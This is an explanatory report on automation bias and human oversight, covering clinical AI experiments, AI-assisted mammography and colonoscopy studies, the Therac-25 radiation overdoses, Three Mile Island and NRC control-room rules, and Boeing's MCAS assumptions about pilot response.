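The physicians' average accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Guessing at random would have given 50 percent, since half of the recordings were abnormal. Even in the first block, the physicians did worse than the AI alone. As the AI got worse, they did better than it but worse than physicians without it. The comparison with unaided physicians uses the first answers of the group that answered before seeing the recommendation, and the accuracy of those answers did not decline. The physicians were evidently correcting some of the AI's errors and adopting others.

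Making an independent judgement first did not help. In the last block, the physicians who had done so scored 52 percent, and those who had seen the recommendation first scored 65 percent. With 24 people in each group and ten recordings, the study is too small to show that cognitive forcing does harm, but it does not support the expectation that it helps. Some of the physicians who judged first abandoned correct answers when the AI disagreed. Their confidence in their first answers also fell over the session, sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians came to doubt themselves rather than the machine. Only six of all 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

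The experiment has limits. It used one laboratory task, with no patient to examine and very little other clinical information. Only 11 of the "physicians" were experienced doctors; 19 were residents and 18 were final-year medical students, although experience did not affect the results. The AI's accuracy fell from 90 percent to zero within 40 recordings. Real malfunctions would probably be subtler, and physicians might find them harder to spot. The blocks also always came in the same order, which may have had some effect, and the results don't show how much of the drop in the last block came from bad recommendations and how much from the mismatched pictures.

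In another experiment, expertise did make a difference. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review reports that wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers, and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones, so even the experts got most of those mammograms wrong. The benefit of expertise is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that simple practice fails to overcome complacency. Long experience of reading mammograms differs from practice with a machine that is usually right, because it gives a radiologist grounds for rejecting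 a bad suggestion.

### Detection without AI after working with it

Bainbridge argued that people lose the skills that automation takes over. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for this effect at four centres in Poland (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one. In late 2021, the centres installed software that marks suspected polyps on the screen. The software then switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors still did many examinations without it.

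Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided examinations from before and after the software arrived, 795 from the three months before and 648 from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years of experience on average. The average number of adenomas found per examination also fell, but the drop was not statistically significant, and the number of advanced adenomas stayed the same.

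This before-and-after comparison shows that detection fell in the same centres, among the same doctors, within a few months of the software's introduction, but without a comparison centre that didn't use the software, it can't show whether detection would have fallen anyway. Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have inspected each patient more quickly, but the researchers had no data on inspection times. The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, and adenomas are far more common in older patients. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for differences that the centres did not record.

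With the software on, the doctors' detection rate was 25.3 percent, still below the 28.4 percent they had achieved before they had it. Yet a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials had found an improvement of about 8 points with such software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of this apparent benefit arose because exposure to AI had made doctors worse at the unaided examinations used for comparison. That is possible, but a change in patients or workload could also have lowered detection both with and without the software.

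Even if the software caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues address the concern that the doctors' abilities had drifted over time by arguing that experienced endoscopists are unlikely to change much over a short period. But that also makes it hard to believe that three months with AI eroded skills built over decades. A drop in effort or attention on days without the software fits the timing better, and the researchers themselves suggest that doctors may become less motivated and less focused. The difference matters because unaided practice might restore a lost skill but would not necessarily make doctors look more carefully. The researchers call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work both with and without the software, in random order.

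### Breast screening, where the combination does well

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial compared this with screening in which software gave each examination a risk score. Two radiologists read the high-scoring examinations and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results, which cover nearly 106,000 women.

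The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers missed at screening and diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per thousand women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers tested whether AI-supported screening was at most 20 percent worse, and it narrowly passed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower with AI support (82 against 93), but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

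Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5 percent with AI support and 73.8 percent without, and the rate of false alarms was the same. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, gives the detection rates as 6.4 and 5.0 cancers per thousand women. With interval cancers at 1.55 and 1.76 per thousand, sensitivity works out to 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5 percent, and 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76), or about 74 percent, so most of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening and only a little from having fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers might never have harmed anyone, although the expert panel thinks their characteristics suggest a real benefit. At the least, AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent with no sign of worse results.

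MASAI did not test whether radiologists can catch the software's mistakes. Its radiologists may well have accepted some wrong suggestions, as Dratsch's did, even though the radiologists and software together did well overall.

The nature of the task explains only part of this success. A mammogram stays on the screen, and the radiologist can judge it without the software and, unlike a pilot, has no other task to manage at the same time. But Schlicker's physicians could replay the heart sounds as often as they liked, and Dratsch's radiologists were also reading mammograms. Both groups followed bad advice even though they could examine the evidence themselves.

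Feedback is a clearer difference. When radiologists recall a woman for further tests, the results eventually show whether she had cancer, and cancers diagnosed between screenings reveal many of the misses. This information comes too late to help with the original image, but a screening programme can use it to check whether radiologists and software together are getting worse. A doctor who overlooks a polyp usually gets no sign of it at the time, and the physicians in Schlicker's study were not told whether their answers were right.

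The division of work probably matters most. The students in Skitka's experiment could rely on the aid instead of looking for themselves. In MASAI, a radiologist still read every examination and the software's score determined which ones a second radiologist also read, so nobody was assigned only to watch for software failures. This sorting also raises the proportion of cancers among the examinations that two radiologists read, which might counteract the reluctance to report rare targets. A low score could increase that reluctance in a radiologist reading alone.

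*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, which kept the human and AI judgements further apart. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This triple reading did better than conventional reading. The design kept the AI from swaying the radiologists' initial readings, although it might still have influenced the conference.

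### Remedies tested in 2025 and 2026

Asking people to commit to a judgement before they see the machine's answer remains a popular proposal. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports on a *Nature Medicine* paper of August 2026 that suggested it as a way to reduce over-reliance. Schlicker and colleagues tested the idea on heart sounds and found no benefit. They note that it might still help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, though it takes extra time. It might also work better if the first answer affected the outcome. In their experiment, the physician could replace that answer after seeing the machine's, whereas in ScreenTrustCAD the radiologists' and the AI's separate judgements both helped decide which cases went to the conference.

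Explanations may make good AI advice more useful, but they do not have a good record of helping people recognise bad advice. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, commenting on the *Nature Medicine* findings, told HospiMedica that methods for explaining AI can themselves encourage automation bias. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 57 studies, found two in which people's reliance on AI did not change despite added explanations or better integration into their work. In an earlier experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points, and by about nine when it came with explanations, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. When the AI was not deliberately biased, predictions with explanations raised accuracy by more than four points.

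Information about where a system tends to fail looks more promising. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes a controlled study in which 272 participants saw an AI's performance presented in one of five ways. Showing them how the AI had performed on similar earlier cases improved their decisions, especially when the AI was confident and wrong. Telling them its overall accuracy did not. This may help explain Schlicker's result, since those physicians knew only an overall figure of 96 percent. But showing past performance requires a record of similar cases with known outcomes, and a sudden malfunction would not appear in that record until somebody had checked some of the new cases.

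Evidence for training people on the machine's failures still comes largely from the older crew experiment, where training about automation bias reduced only commission errors. Wang's participants made better decisions but did not report understanding the system any better. Wang infers that people learn how far to rely on a machine through exposure rather than explanation. This supports letting operators practise on cases where the machine is wrong, but the study compared ways of displaying information and did not test such training. Alberdi (2009) objected that organisations favour training and new procedures even though these do not address every cause of apparent over-reliance.

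Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers do some of the monitoring themselves, using tools that track a system's output across many patients. In their experiment, the AI got each of the last ten recordings wrong. Comparing its answers with the confirmed diagnoses would have revealed this quickly, but 30 of the 48 physicians did not report a decline even when the researchers asked.

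## The Therac-25 radiation machine: safety interlocks replaced by software and operators

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Its operators often had little to check it against except its own display, whereas the physicians in Schlicker's experiment could check the AI against the heart sounds. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, had installed eleven of the machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the most detailed account and draws on lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. Leveson and Turner could learn little about how AECL had developed the software, which one programmer wrote over several years.

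### Two kinds of beam

The Therac-25 could treat shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To produce X-rays, the machine fired its electron beam at a target, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the X-rays that the target gave off. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray mode needed a beam current about 100 times that of electron mode. In electron mode, magnets spread the weaker beam over the treatment area. A turntable rotated the equipment for each mode into the beam's path, so the main danger was that the strong beam would come on without the target and filter in place.

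The earlier Therac-20, based on an older machine that worked without a computer, had guarded against such errors with mechanical interlocks and with circuits that monitored the spreading of the beam independently of the computer. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the outset and decided not to duplicate all of this hardware. In the order of precedence, it gave up engineered safeguards and relied more on warnings and the operators who read them. Software checks replaced many of the interlocks, but the same program set up the beam and checked the set-up, so a single fault could make both fail.

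AECL's March 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them. AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the number.

Hardware interlocks were usual on such machines, but AECL could legally sell one without them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required only a pre-market notification, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already on sale.

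### The overdose of 21 March 1986

The best-documented accidents happened at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler. On 21 March 1986, an operator left a patient in the shielded treatment room, closed the door and typed his prescription at a terminal outside. She entered "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up to correct the letter, then pressed return several times to accept the other entries. AECL had added this shortcut before it installed the first machine, because operators complained that entering everything took too long. The screen showed that the entries were verified and the beam was ready.

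The software had not fully registered her correction. After an operator entered a mode, the program took about eight seconds to set the magnets that bend the beam. It was supposed to check for changes throughout, but a programming error made it stop checking after the first of several steps. If the operator finished a correction within the eight seconds, the program kept the original beam settings, while another part of it responded to the correction by moving the turntable to the electron position. The software did not check that the two matched, so the machine was ready to fire with settings for one mode and equipment for the other.

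The operator pressed "B" to turn the beam on. After a moment the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a treatment pause. It showed a delivered dose of 6 units of radiation, out of the 202 she had requested. This reading was falsely low because the beam had overwhelmed the detectors that measured the dose. A sheet on the machine explained Malfunction 54 only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her 1995 book on computers and safety, AECL had expected to use these messages only during its own development work.

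The operator pressed "P" to proceed, and the machine fired and stopped again with the same message. The patient had felt the first exposure as something like an electric shock, or hot coffee on his back, and was getting up to find help when the second came. The operator did not know this because the video display was unplugged that day and the audio monitor was broken. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads over an area of about a centimetre, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed 180 rads. The patient died of complications five months later.

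### Why pressing "P" had become routine

The Therac-25 could stop in two ways. A "suspend" required the operator to reset the whole machine, while a "pause" let the operator resume treatment with one keystroke, up to five times before the machine forced a reset.

The Tyler operator testified that malfunction messages were common, that most did not involve patient safety, and that she had become insensitive to them. She had also been told in training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. In July 1985, an operator in Hamilton, Ontario, had seen the machine stop with a "no dose" reading and pressed "P" four times. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

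This is review fatigue, the same problem as habitual approval of software commands, but fatigue is only part of the explanation. Even if the operator had given Malfunction 54 her full attention, the display would still have shown that the patient had received 3 percent of his dose, and continuing the treatment is a sensible response to that. The first exposure also happened before any message appeared, so a more cautious operator could have spared him only the second. Skitka's students could have caught the aid's mistakes by checking their gauges, but the Tyler operator's instruments gave readings consistent with the error. As Leveson and Turner argue, a company can't leave verification to operators without giving them some means of detecting errors.

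### The same fault on the Therac-20

AECL had reused some of the Therac-20's software in the Therac-25. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, looked for the same problem in his Therac-20. He had noticed that whenever a new class of students began using the machine, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble stopped for months. The students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger found that certain sequences of corrections blew the fuses, and traced this to the fault that had caused the Tyler overdoses. The fault was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because independent circuits kept the beam from turning on.

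The Therac-20 and Therac-25 offer something close to a controlled comparison. Beginners repeatedly triggered the fault on the Therac-20 without hurting anyone, but a patient died after a practised operator triggered it on the Therac-25. Skill made the Tyler error more likely, because only a fast typist could finish the correction in time. Fritz Hager, the Tyler physicist, had to practise before he could reproduce the malfunction at will.

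The Therac-20's hardware interlocks also hid the software fault. Because nobody was injured, there was little reason to examine the software, and its apparently good record owed more to the hardware around it. AECL's quality assurance manager learned only after the accidents that the Therac-25 contained routines from the Therac-20. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years later, Leveson (2017) concludes that software is safe or unsafe only in a particular context, and that reusing it in a different machine gives no assurance of safety.

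### From denials to hardware

The first known overdose took place in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it, and its engineers said it could not. After the Hamilton accident in July, AECL suspected a faulty switch on the turntable. The company could not reproduce the failure, but it changed the switch mechanism and claimed to have reduced the hazard by a factor of at least 100,000. In February 1986, it told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have caused a patient's burns.

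AECL's engineers also told the Tyler hospital that an overdose was impossible. Hager said they told him they knew of no other accidents, although AECL had investigated the one in Hamilton. The hospital put the machine back into service. On 11 April, the same operator made the same quick correction for another patient, who died three weeks later. This time Hager worked with her until they could reproduce Malfunction 54 and found that it depended on how fast she typed.

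In November 1985, the Canadian Radiation Protection Bureau told AECL that, under Canadian law on radiation-emitting devices, the machine had to suspend treatment after a dose-rate malfunction instead of pausing. It also requested an independent interlock to check the turntable. AECL reduced the number of times an operator could press "P" from five to three, but did not install the interlock. Gordon Symonds, who wrote the bureau's analysis, said that AECL would eventually have had to comply. Meanwhile, hospitals kept treating patients with the machine without the changes.

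After the second Tyler accident, AECL wrote to hospitals telling them to stop using the "up" key, remove its cap and fix the switch open with electrical tape. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard. On 2 May 1986, the FDA declared the machine defective under US radiation safety law and demanded a corrective plan. AECL submitted one in June and revised it five times over the next thirteen months. The FDA pressed for documentation, clearer error messages and proper tests, and refused to let operators keep resuming treatment with a single keypress after some dose-rate and beam-tilt malfunctions.

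Hospitals went on using the Therac-25 while AECL and the FDA negotiated, and in January 1987 a second patient in Yakima received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. The cause was a different programming error. The software checked the turntable only if a counter was not zero, and it added one to the counter on each pass through a routine. The counter could not go higher than 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator pressed "set" at that moment, and the beam came on with the turntable in a third position, meant only for aligning the patient with a light. The Canadian regulator had requested an independent turntable interlock, designed to prevent this, 14 months earlier.

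An FDA official now wrote that the agency could not find every way in which the software might fail. In February 1987, the FDA demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable and asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment with the machine. Canada took similar action. The recommendation was not binding, and hospitals could still treat a patient whose need outweighed the risk.

The final plan of July 1987 included the turntable interlock and a circuit, independent of the software, that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. Operators had to re-enter all the settings after any interruption involving the dose. Ed Miller of the FDA wrote that he couldn't be certain all the software errors had been found, but was confident that the added hardware and software protections would prevent another catastrophe.

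### Accidents as inadequate control

Leveson later set out a general theory called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). Most accident models trace a chain of events back from the loss. Leveson objects that the stopping point is arbitrary, and that investigators who want to assign blame tend to stop when they find a suitable person.

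She treats safety as a problem of control instead. A safe system obeys certain constraints, such as "the X-ray-strength beam must never be on unless the target and filter are in its path". Accidents happen when the system's controllers fail to enforce them adequately. A controller may be a program, a person, a company or a government agency. Each controller needs a goal, some way of acting on the process, feedback about the state of the process, and a model of how the process works. A person's model is a set of beliefs, while a program's consists of its logic and stored values. Accidents often result when the model no longer matches reality.

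Applied to the first Tyler overdose, the theory identifies failures at four levels:

| Controller | Actions | Feedback | False belief or wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Set the beam and turntable, turned on the beam | Keyboard entries, turntable switches, dose detectors | The beam settings matched the corrected prescription |
| Operator | Entered the prescription, pressed "B" and "P" | "Verified", "Malfunction 54", a reading of 6 units; no view or sound of the patient | The patient had received too little radiation |
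| AECL | Designed and modified the machine, advised hospitals | Hospitals' questions and reports, a lawsuit, tests that did not reproduce the fault | The machine could not overdose a patient |
| FDA | Allowed the sale, classified recalls, could demand changes | Mainly manufacturers' reports | After Hamilton, lasting serious harm was unlikely |

The entry for AECL is what the company told hospitals, and some of its staff may have known otherwise. Either way, its statements became part of the feedback others received about the machine. The Yakima physicist later explained that hospital staff had not suspected an overdose in their first patient because AECL had claimed such a large improvement in safety. Each hospital knew about its own unexplained injury, and AECL was in the best position to connect them. US law did not require hospitals to report such incidents to the manufacturer or the FDA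 until 1990.

One criticism of STAMP is that it can make responsibility hard to locate, because it usually finds a contribution at every level. AECL's failure to make the changes a regulator had asked for seems much worse than an operator's keystroke, but both appear in the table as inadequate control. Leveson accepts that the model will probably not be useful in lawsuits, since it does not blame a particular person or group, but she replies that assigning blame and preventing accidents are different purposes. Most of the reports she had studied on recent aerospace accidents involving software stopped after blaming someone, usually the operators, and never explained why they had made their errors. This is a good answer for an engineer redesigning a machine, but a court or regulator would still have to judge who knew about the danger and had the power to remove it.

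In her 2017 retrospective, Leveson reported that engineers were still often replacing hardware interlocks with software. In some later radiation accidents, operators could not see or respond to error messages and were then blamed. She called it unrealistic to rely on operators to detect errors and recover before an accident. She also judged that the FDA's regulation of medical software had become weak after its impressive response to the Therac-25.

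## Nuclear control rooms and the Boeing 737 MAX: regulators' assumptions about operators

AECL could sell the Therac-25 in the United States by showing that it was substantially equivalent to a machine already on the market. Nuclear plants and airliners face a stricter test. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must license a reactor before it runs, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers. Both agencies can therefore examine what a designer expects of the operator while the design can still change. In both industries, a regulation sets a general requirement, and optional official guidance describes how to meet it. The nuclear guidance made a vague requirement more specific, but the aviation guidance let Boeing rely on a pilot response that it had not fully tested.

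### What the operators saw at Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

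A light on the control panel came on when the control system signalled the valve to open, and went out when the signal ended. The operators saw that the light was out and thought the valve was closed. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, which suggested escaping steam, but a valve there had been leaking before the accident and the operators were used to high temperature readings. The gauges for the tank that collected the escaping water were behind the main panel, where the operators couldn't see them. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the system had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than two hours behind.

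Emergency pumps started automatically and began replacing the lost water, but the operators cut them back. They were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling circuit. It read high because the open valve was at the top of the tank and water surged towards it. The operators had learned in training not to let the tank fill completely, and no instrument showed the water level over the fuel. About half the core melted, although little radiation escaped. A supervisor who arrived later suspected the leak, and the crew closed a backup valve. The evidence therefore allowed a correct diagnosis, at least by someone who had not already believed for two hours that the valve was shut.

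The manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had some warning that operators would respond this way. In September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, another of its plants, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. Engineers at the company asked for clearer instructions, but the operators at Three Mile Island did not receive them.

### The rule that followed

The NRC collected many of its post-accident requirements in a staff document called NUREG-0737. Dircks, in *Proposed Rule Related to TMI-2 Requirements for Operating License Applications*, then proposed writing the same set into the regulations. Section 50.34(f), as it appears in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online text of federal regulations, contains a long list of them. Several correspond closely to what went wrong in 1979:

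| Problem at Three Mile Island | Requirement in section 50.34(f) | Kind of safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The light showed only the signal to the relief valve | Direct indication of whether relief and safety valves are open or closed | Information |
| Closed valves blocked the emergency feedwater for eight minutes before anyone noticed | Automatic indication of which safety systems are bypassed or operable, and a display of feedwater flow | Information |
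| No instrument showed plainly that the core was losing its cooling | An unambiguous indication of inadequate core cooling | Information |
| Training simulators did not reproduce this kind of leak | A simulator that can reproduce small leaks | Training |
| The reactor kept running for some seconds after the feedwater pumps and turbine stopped | Automatic shutdown on loss of main feedwater and on turbine trip, for Babcock & Wilcox designs | Automatic protection |

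Most of these help operators understand the plant but leave the decisions to them. The regulation went a little further for boiling-water reactors, a different type from the one at Three Mile Island. It required applicants to study whether emergency cooling should restart automatically if operators stopped it and the water level then fell. Automatic restart would have been closer to the arrangement Fitts and colleagues proposed in 1951, in which a machine monitors the person.

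The control-room clause, 50.34(f)(2)(iii), has the widest reach of the requirements. An applicant must submit a control room design that reflects "state-of-the-art human factor principles" for the NRC's review before committing to build the panels. The timing matters because a company that has already built a control room has a strong reason to defend it. According to FindLaw, applicants under Part 52, the newer route that allows approval of a standard design, must show they comply with the technically relevant parts of the same list.

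A reviewer can check from the wiring diagram whether a light shows a valve's position, but it is harder to check whether a design follows "state-of-the-art" principles. A company could claim to have followed them after hiring a consultant to choose the colours of the displays, so the NRC needed a way to check such claims.

### NUREG-0711, from task analysis to the simulator

The NRC's *NUREG-0711* is a guide for the agency's own reviewers, who examine the design process as well as the finished control room. According to the guide, they examine the process because the first companies to seek certification of new reactor designs had not yet worked out the details, and because many human factors problems arise early in design. The original guide had ten elements, and the third revision, which the NRC issued in November 2012, has twelve.

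The relief valve illustrates how they work. A designer first sets up a human factors programme and reviews operating experience, which would turn up the incident at Davis-Besse. Next, the designer analyses the functions needed for plant safety, such as keeping water in the cooling system. The designer then assigns each function to people, automation, passive features or some combination, and here would have to decide whether a person or a machine should isolate a leaking valve.

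If it is a person, task analysis sets out what they must perceive, decide and do. The operator must notice that the valve is open, distinguish this from other causes of falling pressure, close the backup valve and confirm that the leak has stopped. A light that shows only the command sent to the valve does not show the operator that it is open. The designer then works out how many operators the plant needs and what qualifications they must have, and identifies the human actions that matter most for safety. The displays, procedures and training programme all draw on this analysis, so they should at least be consistent about what the operator is supposed to do.

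Verification checks whether the control room has every display and control that the task analysis called for. It also checks whether these follow accepted guidelines, such as those in NUREG-0700, the NRC's guide to displays and alarms.

Validation tests whether people can use the whole system. Crews work through normal and abnormal scenarios in a simulator while observers record what they do. Morrow and Hughes Green, human factors psychologists at the NRC, write in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear* (2026) that the purpose is to show that workload, task performance and critical actions stay within acceptable limits under realistic conditions. For the relief valve, a realistic test would include the other alarms that went off at the same time. The two remaining elements check that the plant as built matches the design, and that later changes do not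 make operators perform worse.

The crews expect trouble, as in the laboratory experiments on complacency, so validation is better at showing whether operators can diagnose a failure than whether they would notice one during a quiet night shift. Validation is still much more demanding than asking engineers how they think operators will behave.

### How a licence gives guidance its force

NRC's *Human Factors* lists NUREG-0711, NUREG-0700 and a chapter of the Standard Review Plan as the main guidance that staff use to judge whether an applicant has met rules such as the control-room clause. The Standard Review Plan is the manual for reviewing entire applications. Under Section 50.34(h), compliance with the plan "is not a requirement", but applicants for light-water reactors, the ordinary commercial type, must compare their design with it, identify every difference and explain how each alternative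 satisfies the regulations.

This guidance is therefore advisory, but a company that departs from it has to convince the agency, which can refuse it a licence, and arguing delays a very expensive project. An employer who ignores NIOSH's advice on job rotation doesn't have to explain why to anyone. Having to justify a departure has much of the effect of a binding rule, but still allows new designs that the guide doesn't cover.

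*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nuclear reactors among its examples of successful regulation of people and machines working together. That seems right about the method, but the accident record can't show much about its effect because utilities have built so few new American reactors under the rule. The method also depends on reviewers who know enough to reject a bad justification. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC is losing staff faster than usual and that the White House budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time positions. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing that the people leaving were the most experienced.

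### Nuclear rules in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, an executive order directed the NRC to overhaul its regulations. The first large reactor framework to emerge during that effort kept the human factors requirement. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the NRC affirmed the final version of Part 53, a voluntary alternative route to a licence, on 25 March 2026. For applicants on this route, eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires state-of-the-art human factors engineering wherever people support safety or emergency functions, not only in the control room. It also repeats the requirement for direct indication of valve positions.

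Part 53 also turns some of NUREG-0711's method into law. An applicant must provide a function allocation, which sets out how people, automation, active and passive safety features and the plant's inherent characteristics will carry out the safety functions. The NRC must approve the staffing plan, which has to include a way for operators to get help from someone with engineering expertise in situations their procedures and training don't cover. Bainbridge pointed out that written procedures leave this gap.

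The rule distinguishes between plants that need operators to act in an accident and plants that can reach a safe state without them. For the first kind, the company must support its staffing numbers with human factors analyses. The second kind has lighter requirements, in keeping with the order of precedence. But these plants must still have enough operators to monitor a fuelled reactor continually, and an operator must be able to shut it down immediately. Mackworth's experiments suggest that people will be bad at this monitoring. If they are, the design limits the damage, provided the company has correctly identified which accidents the plant can survive without operators.

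Another change that Morrow and Hughes Green describe is that the guidance for Part 53 scales the depth of the human factors review to a design's novelty and importance for safety. This saves effort on simple plants, but reviewers have to decide early how much evidence about operators to ask for, before they have seen much of it.

On 1 July 2026, the NRC proposed a much broader revision of its older rules, including section 50.34. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes new provisions that would let applicants propose alternatives to prescriptive criteria without seeking an exemption. In discussing the changes to section 50.34, it covers accident analyses, containment and the level of detail in construction applications, but does not mention control rooms. The NRC's chairman expected the commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early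 2027. A separate proposal from May, the NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), would create another licensing route for small, low-risk designs. Until the NRC adopts such changes, the control-room clause of 50.34(f) still binds the applicants it covers.

### How one sensor could push the nose down

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, in redesigned housings. These tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack, when the wing meets the oncoming air at a steep angle. To counteract this, Boeing added a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which trimmed the aircraft nose-down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

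The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the original design of MCAS. The system moved the stabiliser when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and one of the two angle-of-attack sensors read above a threshold, even if the other sensor disagreed. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

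On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one from the start of the flight. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew corrected the trim, and MCAS moved the nose down again. In the last six minutes, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The crew countered each movement except the last few, which they did not fully correct. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

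Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Its left sensor read 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees more than the right. Pilots already had instructions for this failure. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA had issued an emergency directive revising the flight manual to instruct pilots to disconnect the electric trim with two cutout switches and leave them off. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and apparently used them. This stopped MCAS, but the nose was still trimmed down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the controls without the electric trim that could have relieved the force. The data show electric trim working again shortly before the crash, which suggests that someone had turned the switches back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later.

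### The pilot response that Boeing assumed

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't, and classified this hazard as "major" in normal flight, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A hazard's classification determines how much protection the design needs, and Boeing based this one on what it expected pilots to do.

Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately relieve the force on the controls, and would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser if the trim kept moving. Boeing told the NTSB that it used these assumptions for all its models.

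Some of this came from binding regulations, which require that pilots be able to counter such a failure without exceptional skill. The assumption that pilots would act immediately was in Advisory Circular 25-7C, the FAA's guide to flight testing. An advisory circular describes an acceptable way to show that a design meets a regulation, and a manufacturer may propose another. The NTSB quotes the passage as saying that "the pilot will take immediate action" to reduce the forces. The passage does not specify a number of seconds or allow for the time a crew might need to work out what is wrong.

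A rough calculation shows how reliable pilots would have to be. Suppose that MCAS activates falsely once in 100,000 flight hours, about the most that the "major" category generally allows, and that the aircraft crashes if the crew fails to stop it. Regulators generally want a catastrophic failure to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, so at most 1 in 10,000 crews could fail. Psychologists would find that an extraordinary success rate for people diagnosing an unfamiliar fault, yet the assessment relied on competent pilots achieving it.

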